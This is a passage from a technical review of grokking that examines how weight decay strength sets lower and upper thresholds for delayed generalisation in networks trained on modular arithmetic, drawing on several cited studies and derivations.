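The task also allows a shortcut. When a random quarter of the composites are in the training set, about 96% of the unseen ones contain the same four images as some training composite, in a different arrangement. A network could therefore answer nearly all of them by learning that position doesn't matter, without learning to add. The final accuracy of 100% suggests the network learned somewhat more than this, but much of the late rise could come from learning to ignore position.

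### Interfering with the internal representation

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and intervened on its last internal layer during training. They used 1,881 training pairs and AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. They measured the spectral entropy H, which falls as the variance of the representation concentrates in fewer directions.

In their ten main runs, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised, around step 14,360. Individual values at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised while H was still above 0.609, which they treat as a threshold that every network crosses first. The 1,020-step lead they report is for a rapid drop in H, by more than 0.05 over five measurements, rather than for crossing 0.609. This drop came before generalisation in all ten runs.

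To test whether this drop matters, Truong and colleagues mixed the representation of each training example with that of another example in the same batch before computing the loss:

mixed representation = 0.9 × own representation + 0.1 × the other's.

In another condition, they also rescaled the weights throughout training so that the weight norm followed the same path as in the unmixed runs.

| Condition | Networks that generalised | Average step at generalisation |
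|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing with matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Mixing alone delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). With matched norms, the average delay was 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005). The 8,304-step figure understates the delay because it leaves out the two networks that had not generalised by step 50,000. The delay is unlikely to be due to chance, and a difference in weight norm cannot explain it.

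It is much less certain that entropy explains it. If the other example is effectively random, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. H depends only on how the variance is shared among directions, so mixing does not change H directly. Mixing can affect H only by changing what the network learns, and it may change much else too. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing could alter the gradients and AdamW's running averages.

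They also report that mixing kept H from falling below 0.609. All ten of these networks still generalised, so generalisation does not require H to fall below that value.

The study has no control for the matched-norm condition in which the weights are rescaled without mixing. The matched-norm condition took about 3,200 steps longer than mixing alone, so rescaling may cause some delay by itself. Because λ was 1 throughout, the study also does not test whether weight decay causes the fall in entropy.

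A large fall in H is not enough for generalisation. In a fully connected network trained at p = 41, H dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task generalised at step 1,600.

The difference seems to lie in which directions the networks kept. To generalise, a representation has to concentrate into directions that contain information about the answer. Truong and colleagues measured how strongly the main directions correlated with sine and cosine waves of the correct answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.052 in the fully connected network. In five transformers at p = 97, a similar score rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.62 at generalisation. Other fully connected networks, including Musat's, do learn modular addition, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation.

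### Why weight decay can tighten classes

Sakamoto and Sato give a firmer proof that decay can organise a representation, though in a different sense: it reduces the variance within classes.

Let A be the matrix that produces the last internal representation and B the matrix that turns it into scores, with no non-linearity between them. At small learning rates, the loss changes BᵀB and AAᵀ by equal amounts, so it has almost no effect on their difference. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially, at a rate set by ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient. When the difference is close to zero, ‖Bu‖ ≈ ‖Aᵀu‖ for every direction u, so A produces almost no output along directions that B maps to zero.

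Once the network has fitted its training set, examples of the same class have nearly equal scores. Their representations can differ much only in directions that don't affect B's output, and weight decay has removed A's contribution to those directions. The representations within each class must therefore be close together.

The proof gives upper bounds of order 1/η on the time to fit the training data and 1/(ηλ) on the time for each class's representations to tighten, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because these are only upper bounds, a long gap between the two is possible but not guaranteed. The proof assumes squared loss, ordinary gradient descent, small λ and a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples.

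A further result connects tight classes with test error. Let v be the variance within a class, including unseen examples, and let m be the distance from the class mean to the boundary with a rival class, when the mean is on the correct side. The probability of confusing the two is at most

v/(v + m²).

This bound weakens as the number of classes grows, because it adds up a separate limit for each rival. If m and v are the same for every rival, guaranteeing an error below 1% requires m² to be about 900 times v with ten classes and about 9,600 times v with 97.

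Estimating v from the training set is also difficult in modular addition. The theorem bounds the estimation error by 1/√n times other factors, where n is the number of training examples per class. Training on 30% of the table at p = 97 gives an n of only about 29.

### Tight classes in experiments

Sakamoto and Sato tested their account on 1,000 handwritten digits, using a four-layer network with starting weights eight times the usual size. At every decay strength they tried, the variance within classes fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted its training set. Stronger decay made both changes happen earlier. They found the same pattern on a dataset of clothing images.

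Varying λ tests the role of weight decay more directly than the entropy study does. It still doesn't isolate the effect of tight classes, because stronger decay also speeds up other changes in the weights.

The delay disappeared in a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Its classes were already fairly tight when it first fitted the training set, and test accuracy rose along with training accuracy. This agrees with the proposed link between tight classes and generalisation, and shows that classes can tighten without a slow phase driven by weight decay.

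In a small transformer trained on digits, by contrast, test accuracy did not track the variance within classes. Accuracy improved as NC1 fell. NC1 also reflects the distance between class centres, and low variance within classes is of little use if the centres are too close together.

Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular addition because, they argue, its answers have an order, which makes it more like regression than classification. This reason is unconvincing because the networks in these experiments classify each input as one of p separate answers and receive no information about the order of those answers.

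Han and colleagues found early clustering on modular arithmetic in a two-layer transformer trained with λ = 1, which seems to conflict with this account. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the clustering measure, which falls as clustering increases, combines the variance within classes with the distance between their centres. Because the centres naturally move apart as a network fits its training set, they argue, the early clustering may reflect separation alone. The objection is fair, but it does not establish that the classes tightened later, which would require measuring the variance separately.

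The reply does not cover the ResNet-18 image classifier that Han and colleagues trained with a penalty on clustering. The penalty raised the measure, while accuracy on unseen photographs stayed around 78%. The measure is ambiguous here too, because the penalty could have raised it by bringing the class centres together without loosening the classes. When they added cropped and mirrored photographs to the training data, accuracy reached 94%, but the same penalty no longer raised the measure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the more accurate networks need clustering. None of the networks in the original comparison used weight decay, yet those trained without the penalty still formed clusters.

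## Too little decay: the lower threshold

Weaker decay slows the drift towards a low weight norm, and if λ is small enough, the network will not generalise before training stops. Several researchers report a value of λ at which this happens, but it is often unclear whether that value limits what the network can learn or only reflects how long they trained it.

### Four quantities called critical

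Discussions of a "critical" amount of weight decay can refer to any of four quantities, and only two of them are values of λ.

- **The bound E.** Gu, Chen and colleagues assume that the weight decay term W is below E, but they never calculate E.
- **The critical weight norm.** This is the weight norm at which generalisation begins in a given setup. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a norm of about 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3.
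- **The lower decay threshold.** This is the smallest λ at which a network generalises within a given number of training steps.
- **The upper decay threshold.** Above this λ, a network can no longer generalise, however long it trains.

The two thresholds are values of weight decay, which is a training setting, whereas E and the critical norm describe the weights themselves. If W is the squared norm, a network satisfies W < E once its norm is below √E, so the critical norm is the closest we have to a measurement of E. The proof by Gu, Chen and colleagues doesn't connect E to the critical norm.

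### Measuring the lower threshold

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Verma trained 210 transformers on half of the pairs in addition modulo 97, testing 13 values of λ with 10 to 30 random seeds each. Each network had four layers, eight attention heads (units that decide which inputs to combine) and about 820,000 parameters. Verma used AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512, so one epoch over the 4,704 training pairs takes nine or ten steps.

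Hardly any networks generalised at the weakest settings, while roughly 90 to 100% did so for λ between 0.1 and 2.0. To locate the change, Verma fitted a logistic curve in log λ, which gives the probability of generalising as

P(λ) = 1/(1 + (λ_c/λ)^k),

where k sets the steepness. Half of the networks generalise at λ = λ_c. The fit gave λ_c = 0.0158, with a 95% interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Because this is the halfway point, some networks can be expected to generalise below it.

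Stronger decay also brought generalisation forward, from epoch 1,090 at λ = 0.1 to epoch 83 at λ = 2.0. Verma fitted these times with

time ∝ (λ − λ_c)^(−ν)

and found ν = 0.757, with an interval of 0.725 to 0.799. Physicists use formulas of this kind near phase transitions. Here the formula implies that the time to generalise becomes infinite as λ falls to λ_c, so a network below λ_c would never generalise.

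The exponent ν is poor evidence for such a barrier, because similar values arise without one. In the λ sweep of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the time to generalise fell from 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 to 2,100 at λ = 1. This gives an exponent of 0.78 with no threshold, or 0.73 with Verma's λ_c of 0.0158 subtracted from λ. Both lie within Verma's interval for ν. A delay proportional to 1/λ, plus a fixed time for fitting the training set, can produce both values. Verma also held λ_c fixed when estimating ν, so the interval excludes the uncertainty in λ_c.

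### Other operations and architectures

Verma repeated the measurement with four operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) and, mainly on addition, with three other types of network. The three were the MLP, a plain fully connected network, and the LSTM and the newer Mamba, which both read their inputs one after another and keep a memory of them. These runs lasted 10,000 epochs.

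| Network | Task | λ_c | 95% interval | Networks that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Four operations | 0.0077 | 0.0056 to 0.0106 | 102 of 140 |
| Larger transformer | Four operations | 0.0128 | 0.0076 to 0.0194 | 82 of 140 |
| Mamba | Addition | 0.0144 | 0.0106 to 0.0159 | 46 of 70 |
| LSTM | Addition | 0.0365 | 0.0299 to 0.0473 | 22 of 70 |
| MLP | Addition | 0.0511 | 0.0495 to 0.0591 | 13 of 70 |

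The change was abrupt in the MLP, where no network generalised below λ = 0.05, three of ten did at 0.05, and all ten did at 0.07. It was more gradual in the LSTM, where one of ten generalised at 0.02, two at 0.03 and nine at 0.05. The networks differ in size as well as type, and Verma doesn't propose a mechanism for the order of the thresholds. The larger transformer has 19 million parameters, about 23 times as many as the small one, but their intervals overlap, so these runs don't show that the threshold changes with size.

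The small transformers' threshold was 0.0158 in the main experiment on addition but 0.0077 when four operations were pooled, and the two intervals do not overlap. Verma attributes the difference to the mix of tasks and the choice of λ values. The mix of tasks is an unlikely reason, because the other operations were no easier than addition. Subtraction was the hardest, with 49% of its networks generalising, compared with 70 to 73% for each of the others. Pooling the operations should therefore have raised the threshold.

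Another of Verma's experiments conflicts with a barrier at 0.0158. In it, all ten ordinary small transformers trained on addition at λ = 0.015 generalised. The logistic curve implies that each had a roughly even chance, in which case all ten would generalise about once in a thousand attempts. Longer training could explain both discrepancies, but Verma does not state how many epochs the 210 main runs lasted.

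### A threshold or a deadline

Suppose a network generalises after C/(ηλ) steps, where C depends on the task and the network. If training stops after T steps, only networks with

λ ≥ C/(ηT)

generalise in time. The smallest workable λ then depends on T, and training for ten times as long reduces it tenfold. It is a deadline, and says nothing about what the network could eventually learn.

The 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 in the *Delay Law* sweep give C/η = 1,270. That implies a lower threshold of 0.025 for a run of 50,000 steps and 0.0025 for one of 500,000. At λ = 0.01, the network would need 127,000 steps.

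*Delay Law* stopped its runs at λ = 0.01 after 15,000 steps, when none of the ten networks had generalised. The paper concludes that decay this weak leaves no gap between the memorising and generalising norms, but its measurements suggest that the networks needed more time. Between fitting the training set and the end of the run, their squared norm fell 19%, from 14,686 to 11,877. Decay alone could have removed at most 26% in 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell 86% before its final measurement, so the networks at λ = 0.01 had completed only a small part of that decline.

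At λ = 0.001, the squared norm rose from 14,808 to 15,060. Decay could have removed only 3% of it, and the loss gradient added more than that. A 1/λ law measured between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 may therefore not hold for decay this weak.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, avoided much of this problem by training weakly decayed networks for longer. Xu trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at once, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and half of the input pairs. The training limit rose from 30,000 steps at λ = 1 to 250,000 at λ = 0.1, and all three networks at each non-zero λ generalised.

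| λ | Average steps to generalise on addition | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |

If Xu had stopped every run at 20,000 steps, a threshold would have appeared between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. With a limit of 50,000 steps, it would have appeared between 0.1 and 0.2. With the longer limits that Xu used, no threshold appeared among the non-zero values tested. This is the clearest evidence that, at least down to λ = 0.1, an apparent lower threshold can result from stopping training too early.

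Xu suggests that a critical value near λ = 0.3 separates fast from slow generalisation. Networks generalised on both sides of this value, so it is not a lower threshold. The number of steps needed to generalise does not change abruptly there either, since multiplying it by λ gives almost the same result at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Xu bases the case for two regimes partly on the curvature of the loss, which varied strongly with λ above 0.3 but little below it.

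C varies too much between setups for a lower threshold found in one to apply to another. When Xu added a third task, x² + y² modulo 97, the slowest network at λ = 0.1 needed 232,400 of its 250,000 steps. The transformers that Manir and Rupa trained at λ = 1, with only 20% of the addition table, took 54,000 steps on average. If the 1/λ law holds for them, their threshold for a run of 400,000 steps would be 0.135, about forty times the value implied by the *Delay Law* network, which trained on half of the table.

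The random seed also affects when a network generalises. Manir and Rupa's five transformers did so between steps 32,000 and 80,000 at the same λ. Under the 1/λ law, the lowest λ at which each would generalise within 400,000 steps would range from 0.08 to 0.2. The success rate across such networks would rise gradually with λ, much like Verma's logistic curve. We therefore cannot determine from a smooth curve whether the threshold is due to the limit on training steps.

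### What theory predicts

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derives a deadline from a simplified model of feature learning. Let Λ measure how readily training can change a network's output in a direction that matters for the task. After the network fits its training set, Λ grows from Λ₀ towards a limit Λ*. The network generalises when Λ passes some level Λ_g below that limit. For weak decay, the paper's equation reduces to

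number of steps = C/(ηλ), with C = ¼ ln((Λ*² − Λ₀²)/(Λ*² − Λ_g²)).

A network that starts with better features has a larger Λ₀ and a shorter delay before it generalises. If Λ₀ = 0, C is about 0.42 when Λ_g is 90% of Λ* and about 0.98 when Λ_g is 99% of Λ*.

In this model, reducing λ raises the limit Λ* slightly. If a network can generalise at one value of λ, it can therefore also do so at any smaller positive value, given enough time. The lower threshold exists only because training time is limited. The derivation assumes squared loss, coupled decay and a constant positive link between the remaining error and the growth of Λ, so it doesn't directly apply to Verma's AdamW runs.

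To test the prediction, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, each with a different combination of η and λ. At weak decay, the boundary between memorising and generalising networks followed η ∝ 1/λ, as expected if networks must generalise before a training deadline. A similar grid of 1,890 transformers gave the same result. The paper fitted the boundary's position to the data, so the experiment tests its shape but not the predicted value of C. All networks on the main grid trained for the same number of steps, but the time when test accuracy first rose also scaled as 1/(ηλ), so stopping earlier would have moved the boundary.

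A true lower threshold is possible if memorising fits the training set better than the rule does. Verma proves a simple version of this for networks that minimise L + λΩ, where L is the training loss and Ω the complexity of the solution. If the memorising solution has loss L_M and complexity Ω_M, and the generalising one has L_G and Ω_G, the generalising solution wins only when

λ > (L_G − L_M)/(Ω_M − Ω_G).

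If the rule has a loss of 0.05 and a complexity of 50, and memorising has a loss of 0 and a complexity of 100, the threshold is 0.05/(100 − 50) = 0.001, however long the network trains. Wrong training labels could produce such a difference in loss, because a network that follows the rule does not reproduce them. In ordinary modular addition every label is correct, so the rule can fit the training set as well as memorising does. The difference in loss is then zero, and the rule has the lower total of loss and penalty for any positive λ. The argument treats decay as a penalty on the loss, so its numerical threshold cannot be used directly for AdamW.

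### Verma's formula for the threshold

Although Verma describes the main result in terms of critical behaviour, an appendix derives a threshold that depends on the length of training. It assumes that the weight norm N falls exponentially towards a final value:

N(t) = N_end + (N_start − N_end) e^(−ηκλt).

Here κ is a correction for AdamW. Verma requires the norm to complete 99% of its fall by the end of training, time T, which gives

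λ_c = ln(100)/(ηκT).

This is the deadline formula with C = 4.6/κ. For κ = 18.6 and T = 20,000, it gives a lower threshold of 0.0124, inside the measured interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Verma calls this comparison a calibrated consistency check because κ comes from a fit to one of the training runs.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on requiring the network's norm to complete 99% of its fall. Verma justifies this figure by the 99% test accuracy that defines generalisation, but a network may answer 99% of new pairs correctly before its norm has fallen that far. Requiring 90% would halve the result to 0.0062, and requiring 50% would reduce it to 0.0019.

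The value of κ is also poorly determined. The fitted starting norm was 200, the highest value Verma allowed, although the first saved norm, at epoch 100, was only 55. If the limit were 100, a curve through the same first point with the same final norm would have κ ≈ 10, and the threshold would rise to about 0.023. When Verma fitted only the first 5,000 epochs for five seeds, κ ranged from 8.1 to 19.2. Three of the resulting thresholds fell inside the measured interval, and the other two were 0.027 and 0.028.

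Much of κ may come from measuring time in epochs rather than steps. Verma's checkpoints are numbered in epochs, and an epoch contains nine or ten steps, each of which applies decay. Dividing 18.6 by the number of steps per epoch leaves a correction of about 2 per step.

The formula is less accurate for the experiments known to have lasted 10,000 epochs. Halving T doubles the predicted threshold to 0.025, but the measured value for the small transformers was 0.0077. A simpler estimate, which holds λ × epochs constant, comes closer. With λ = 0.1, the model generalised at epoch 1,090, so the product is 109 and the estimated threshold for 10,000 epochs is 0.011. This is just above the measured interval, although the measured value covers four operations and the estimate covers only addition.

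The same estimate would match the measured threshold of 0.0158 if the main runs had lasted about 6,900 epochs. If they lasted 20,000, it would give 0.0055, roughly a third of the measured value, and training ending too soon would not be enough to explain the result. One test would be to repeat the λ sweep with several training lengths T. If the threshold exists only because training ended too soon, it should fall in proportion to 1/T, whereas a true threshold should level off as T increases.

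### Is the change a phase transition?

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delayed generalisation behaves like a phase transition, such as the sudden loss of magnetism in heated iron. In a finite system, even a true phase transition is slightly gradual, and it becomes sharper as the system grows. Physicists therefore compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Bi and colleagues used the modulus p as the system size and kept the network the same.

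They measured how strongly the network's internal representation concentrates in a few directions. Their measure m is the logarithm of the variance in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others. For each setting they trained 50 networks with different seeds and calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets mean an average over seeds. If every network has the same m, U is 2/3. If half have m = 1 and half have m = 3, U drops to 0.45. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point.

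The curves crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 for 13 primes between 53 and 251. A finer search with primes up to 397 put the crossing at 0.418. The largest variation between seeds also kept growing with p, as expected at a phase transition, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off. However, Bi and colleagues tested only one curve that levels off, and could not determine whether the transition is continuous or involves a jump.

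Bi and colleagues' results are good evidence for a sharp change as the training fraction varies, but not for a critical λ, because they held λ at 1 throughout the main analysis. Their crossings locate a critical training fraction, although Verma's comparison of theories lists them as a way to locate λ_c. A separate map at p = 113, which Bi and colleagues present only as context, covers a range of both quantities and shows that the range of training fractions in which networks generalise shifts with λ.

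Bi and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out that the training fraction a network needs to generalise depends on how long it trains. Every run stopped by step 40,000, which is 20 decay times at η = 0.0005 and λ = 1. Manir and Rupa's transformers needed between 32 and 80 decay times when trained on 20% of the table, so some of Bi and colleagues' runs on small fractions may have stopped too soon.

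A deadline of this kind would be hard to notice, because the boundary could look fixed even if it depended on training time. In Power and colleagues' S5 experiments, removing 1% of the data lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, training ten times as long would lower the smallest workable training fraction by only about six percentage points. To show that λ has a critical value, a finite-size study would need to vary λ and the length of training as well as p.

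### Generalising without decay, and losing the rule later

The division network of Power and colleagues generalised without decay after nearly a million steps, so decay is not the only route to generalisation. If it were, the deadline formula would imply that a network with λ = 0 never generalises. None of Xu's networks without decay generalised, but their training was limited to between 50,000 and 250,000 steps. If something other than decay can produce generalisation after T₀ steps, the lower threshold is zero for training that lasts at least that long.

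*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found no sharp lower limit on weight decay in networks with about 12,000 parameters trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. The share that generalised was 20% without decay, 27% at λ = 0.01 and 90% at λ = 0.1, so decay made generalisation much more likely here but was not necessary for it. This task is much smaller than the usual one, with only 100 pairs in the whole table.

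A network that has learned the rule can lose it with further training. Verma trained 20 small transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four λ values. All five kept their accuracy at λ = 0.1, compared with four at λ = 0.5, three at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2. In a separate run of the same length at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46%. These networks kept the same training set throughout, whereas those of Varma and colleagues lost the rule when most of their training data were removed.

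Verma tracked the attention heads to look for what goes wrong. The heads became more alike around the time of generalisation and then diverged, but in the network that fell to 46% they became nearly identical again. Resetting two of the eight heads during training reduced the later divergence but had no clear effect on when networks generalised or on their final accuracy. Verma then used measurements from epoch 1,000 to predict the outcomes of 50 new runs. The best method scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.85 Verma had set as the standard for a useful predictor.

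Verma suggests that losses are concentrated at stronger decay, but the difference between five of five and three of five could easily be due to chance. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the opposite pattern in a fully connected network. Without decay, the network generalised but later lost much of its accuracy on unseen examples. With λ = 0.01, accuracy dipped slightly after generalisation and then stayed near its peak for a long time. A λ too small to speed up generalisation much may therefore still help a network stay accurate on unseen examples.

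## Too much decay: the upper threshold

Longer training can often make up for weak decay, but not for decay above the upper threshold. The pull of decay on a weight grows in proportion to λ, while the error that drives learning is at most about as large as the correct answer. When λ is too large, the two balance before the network has learned enough of the rule, and further training doesn't help. Theories give the threshold exactly for simplified models, but in trained networks it varies widely with the optimiser and the architecture.

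### When zero weights become the best solution

The most general result is that too much decay can stop a network from learning anything. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied linear networks trained with squared loss and coupled decay. They proved that, with at least one hidden layer and a large enough λ, the sum of loss and penalty is lowest when all the weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

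A network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output shows why. Give both weights the value b, so that the prediction is b²x. Suppose that x² averages 1, and let S be the average of xy, which measures how strongly the input signals the correct output y. Apart from a constant, the loss plus the penalty is

½b⁴ − Sb² + λb².

The minimum is at b² = S − λ if λ is below S, and at b = 0 otherwise. When y = x, S is 1, so the network's output is 80% of the correct value at λ = 0.2 and zero from λ = 1 upwards.

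With a second hidden layer, the output disappears suddenly. The prediction is now b³x, and the total is

½b⁶ − Sb³ + (3/2)λb².

For very small b the last term is the largest, so any small change from zero weights raises the total. Zero weights are therefore a local minimum at every positive λ. With S = 1, the best output strength b³ falls from 1 to 0.5 as λ rises to about 0.40, then jumps to zero. The non-zero solution remains a local minimum up to about λ = 0.47. A network that starts with large weights can therefore keep working slightly above the 0.40 threshold, while one that starts close to zero can get stuck at zero even below the threshold.

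Ziyin and Ueda proved that the change is gradual with one hidden layer and abrupt with two or more. Ordinary linear regression has no such transition, because the penalty shrinks its weights smoothly without ever making them all zero. In their experiments, the output vanished at about λ = 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and at about 0.15 with two. Networks with tanh units, which are nearly linear around zero, behaved the same way. The theory may not extend to ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

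A network with several outputs can lose its features one at a time as λ rises. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) calculated the λ at which each feature disappears from a linear network. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, a network with one hidden layer loses features with signals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports a similar sequence of five transitions in a handwritten-digit classifier, and links them to features the network gains or loses.

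*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains these transitions by the curvature of the loss. In the network with one hidden unit, the total loss near b = 0 is (λ − S)b². This curves downwards while λ is below S, so training moves the weights away from zero. Once λ exceeds S, it curves upwards, and training moves nearby weights towards zero.

All these thresholds affect training and unseen examples equally. A network can stop generalising at a smaller λ while still fitting its training set.

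### A weak rule among noise

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a model that can fail in this way. The label y is +1 or −1. One input, the true feature, equals εy, so its sign always gives the label, but ε is small. The other d inputs are random noise of typical size 1, unrelated to the label. With z for the noise inputs and u, v and w for the weights, the prediction is

uv × εy + w · z.

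Let c = εuv be the contribution of the true feature. A perfect model has c = 1 and w = 0.

In a small training set, noise partly matches the labels by chance, and the model can memorise by using it. With n examples, where n > d, the noise inputs can account for about d/n of the squared labels, leaving a share ρ = (n − d)/n that only the true feature can explain. The noise weights adjust quickly to whatever the true feature has not yet explained, after which the training loss is about ½ρ(1 − c)².

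Decay acts on u and v separately. For a given c, the lowest penalty on the two is λc/ε, so a weak feature is expensive to use. Ignoring the small penalty on the noise weights, the total is

½ρ(1 − c)² + λc/ε,

which has its minimum at

c* = 1 − λ/(ερ),

or at zero if this is negative. Without noise inputs, ρ is 1 and the true feature vanishes at λ = ε, exactly as in Ziyin and Ueda's theorem. Noise lowers that limit, because the labels it has already fitted no longer contribute to the error that makes c grow.

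The model answers a new example correctly when c outweighs the noise term, which has a typical size of ‖w‖. Its test accuracy is therefore Φ(c/‖w‖), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An accuracy of 95% requires c to be at least 1.645 times ‖w‖. The noise weights settle at

‖w‖ ≈ (1 − c) √(d/(n − d)).

The main experiments used 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01. This gives ρ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 3(1 − c), so the target requires c ≥ 4.93(1 − c), or c ≥ 0.831. Therefore λ/(ερ) can be at most 0.169. Since ερ = 0.001, the upper threshold is about λ = 0.00017.

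At λ = 0.0001, c settles at 0.9 and test accuracy at 99.9%. At λ = 0.0002, these fall to 0.8 and 91%. At λ = 0.001, the true feature is gone and test accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The model still fits about 99.9% of the training labels from the noise inputs alone, so this much decay makes memorisation permanent. The upper threshold therefore depends on the accuracy required: it is about 0.00013 for 99%, and 0.001 for anything better than chance.

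More data raises the threshold considerably, as the same formulas show for three combinations of examples and noise inputs:

| Examples | Noise inputs | ρ | c needed for 95% accuracy | Upper threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 395 | 0.0125 | 0.936 | 0.000008 |
| 400 | 360 | 0.1 | 0.831 | 0.00017 |
| 720 | 360 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.0019 |

Increasing the training set from 400 to 720 examples, with 360 noise inputs, raises the threshold about elevenfold. A factor of five comes from the larger ρ, since noise explains less of the labels. The rest comes from the smaller noise weights, which allow a smaller c to reach the target. With 720 examples, noise alone would fit only about 84% of the training labels, so early memorisation would also be less complete.

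The formulas hold in the limit of large n, but the experiments agree with them. With 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, the model missed the 95% target at λ = 0.001 but reached it with a smaller λ and with no weight decay. With ε = 0.1, it reached the target at every λ shown. With 395 noise inputs and a very weak signal, even λ = 0.00001 was too large.

Decay isn't needed for delayed generalisation in this model. With time t measured as learning rate times steps, the true feature grows according to

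dc/dt = 2ερ c (1 − λ/(ερ) − c).

The growth is slow because ε is small. In the experiment with 360 noise inputs, the model without decay reaches 95% test accuracy only at about t = 1,900 if c starts at 0.1. As c grows, it fits the labels that the noise weights had been fitting, and those weights shrink even without a penalty. In the experiments without decay, test accuracy always ended at 100%, and the delay grew in proportion to the logarithm of 1/c, using the initial value of c, as predicted.

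This depends on having more examples than noise inputs. If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise inputs can fit every label exactly. The analysis predicts that a weak true feature then stops growing and any amount of weight decay removes it, leaving test accuracy at chance.

### Features that grow from the remaining error

The model above receives the true feature as an input, whereas a network learning modular addition must form its own features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* describes that process for a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained with squared loss and coupled decay. It follows one task-relevant direction in the network's output, such as one of the waves that make up the correct answers. Let y be the size of the correct output in that direction, and let the error e be the network's output in that direction minus y. Λ again measures how readily training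 can change the output in that direction.

The loss reduces the error at a rate Λ. Decay shrinks every weight at a rate λ, and because the output multiplies two layers of weights, it shrinks the output at a rate 2λ. Together these give

de/dt = −Λe − 2λ(e + y).

The error stops changing at

e = −2λy/(Λ + 2λ).

The output therefore falls short of the correct size by a fraction of 2λ/(Λ + 2λ). With λ = 0.1, the shortfall is 10% in a direction with Λ = 1.8 but 50% in one with Λ = 0.2. Decay leaves the largest relative error where the network's features are weakest. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because the correct answer only needs to have the highest score.

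The remaining error goes on changing the features. If a measures how strongly it does so,

dΛ/dt = −ae − 2λΛ.

Since e is negative, the first term strengthens the feature as long as a is positive. The second is the direct effect of decay, which weakens it. Once the error has settled, substituting its value gives

dΛ/dt = 2λ (ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

Decay thus acts in both directions. Without it, no error remains in this model and Λ stops growing. With very strong decay, the output in this direction is almost zero and the error is nearly −y. It can't grow further, so the strengthening term levels off near ay, while the weakening term 2λΛ keeps rising with λ. The two are equal when Λ(Λ + 2λ) = ay, which has the positive solution

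Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

The network generalises only if Λ can pass the level Λ_g. Setting Λ* equal to Λ_g gives the upper decay threshold:

λ = (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g).

If ay = 1 and Λ_g = 0.8, the upper threshold for λ is (1 − 0.64)/1.6 = 0.225. At λ = 0.1, Λ passes 0.8 before settling at 0.905, so the network generalises. At λ = 0.3, Λ settles at 0.744, so the network doesn't generalise even with longer training.

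These values of λ are in normalised units, and the equivalent software settings are usually much smaller. PyTorch's squared loss averages over examples and outputs, so with 368 training examples and 23 outputs each, a normalised λ of 0.225 corresponds to a setting of about 0.000053.

Stronger decay eventually prevents fitting as well. The network produces a fraction Λ/(Λ + 2λ) of the correct output. If it needs at least a fraction g in some representative direction of strength Λ_fit to answer the training examples correctly, then

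λ ≤ Λ_fit (1 − g)/(2g).

With Λ_fit = 1 and g = 0.5, this limit is 0.5. A network with the example's numbers would generalise at λ = 0.1, memorise permanently at 0.3 and fail to fit at 0.6.

The derivation assumes that the direction evolves independently of the others and that a is positive and roughly constant. Neither assumption follows from the architecture. Some evidence supports the growth itself. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, after training accuracy was already high.

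A more direct test used 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and training examples within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of an already trained network. After that, both trained in the same way. The networks that had the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better early features seem to shorten the delay, as the theory predicts. But λ was the same throughout, so the experiment does not test the upper threshold.

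### Slower learning just below the threshold

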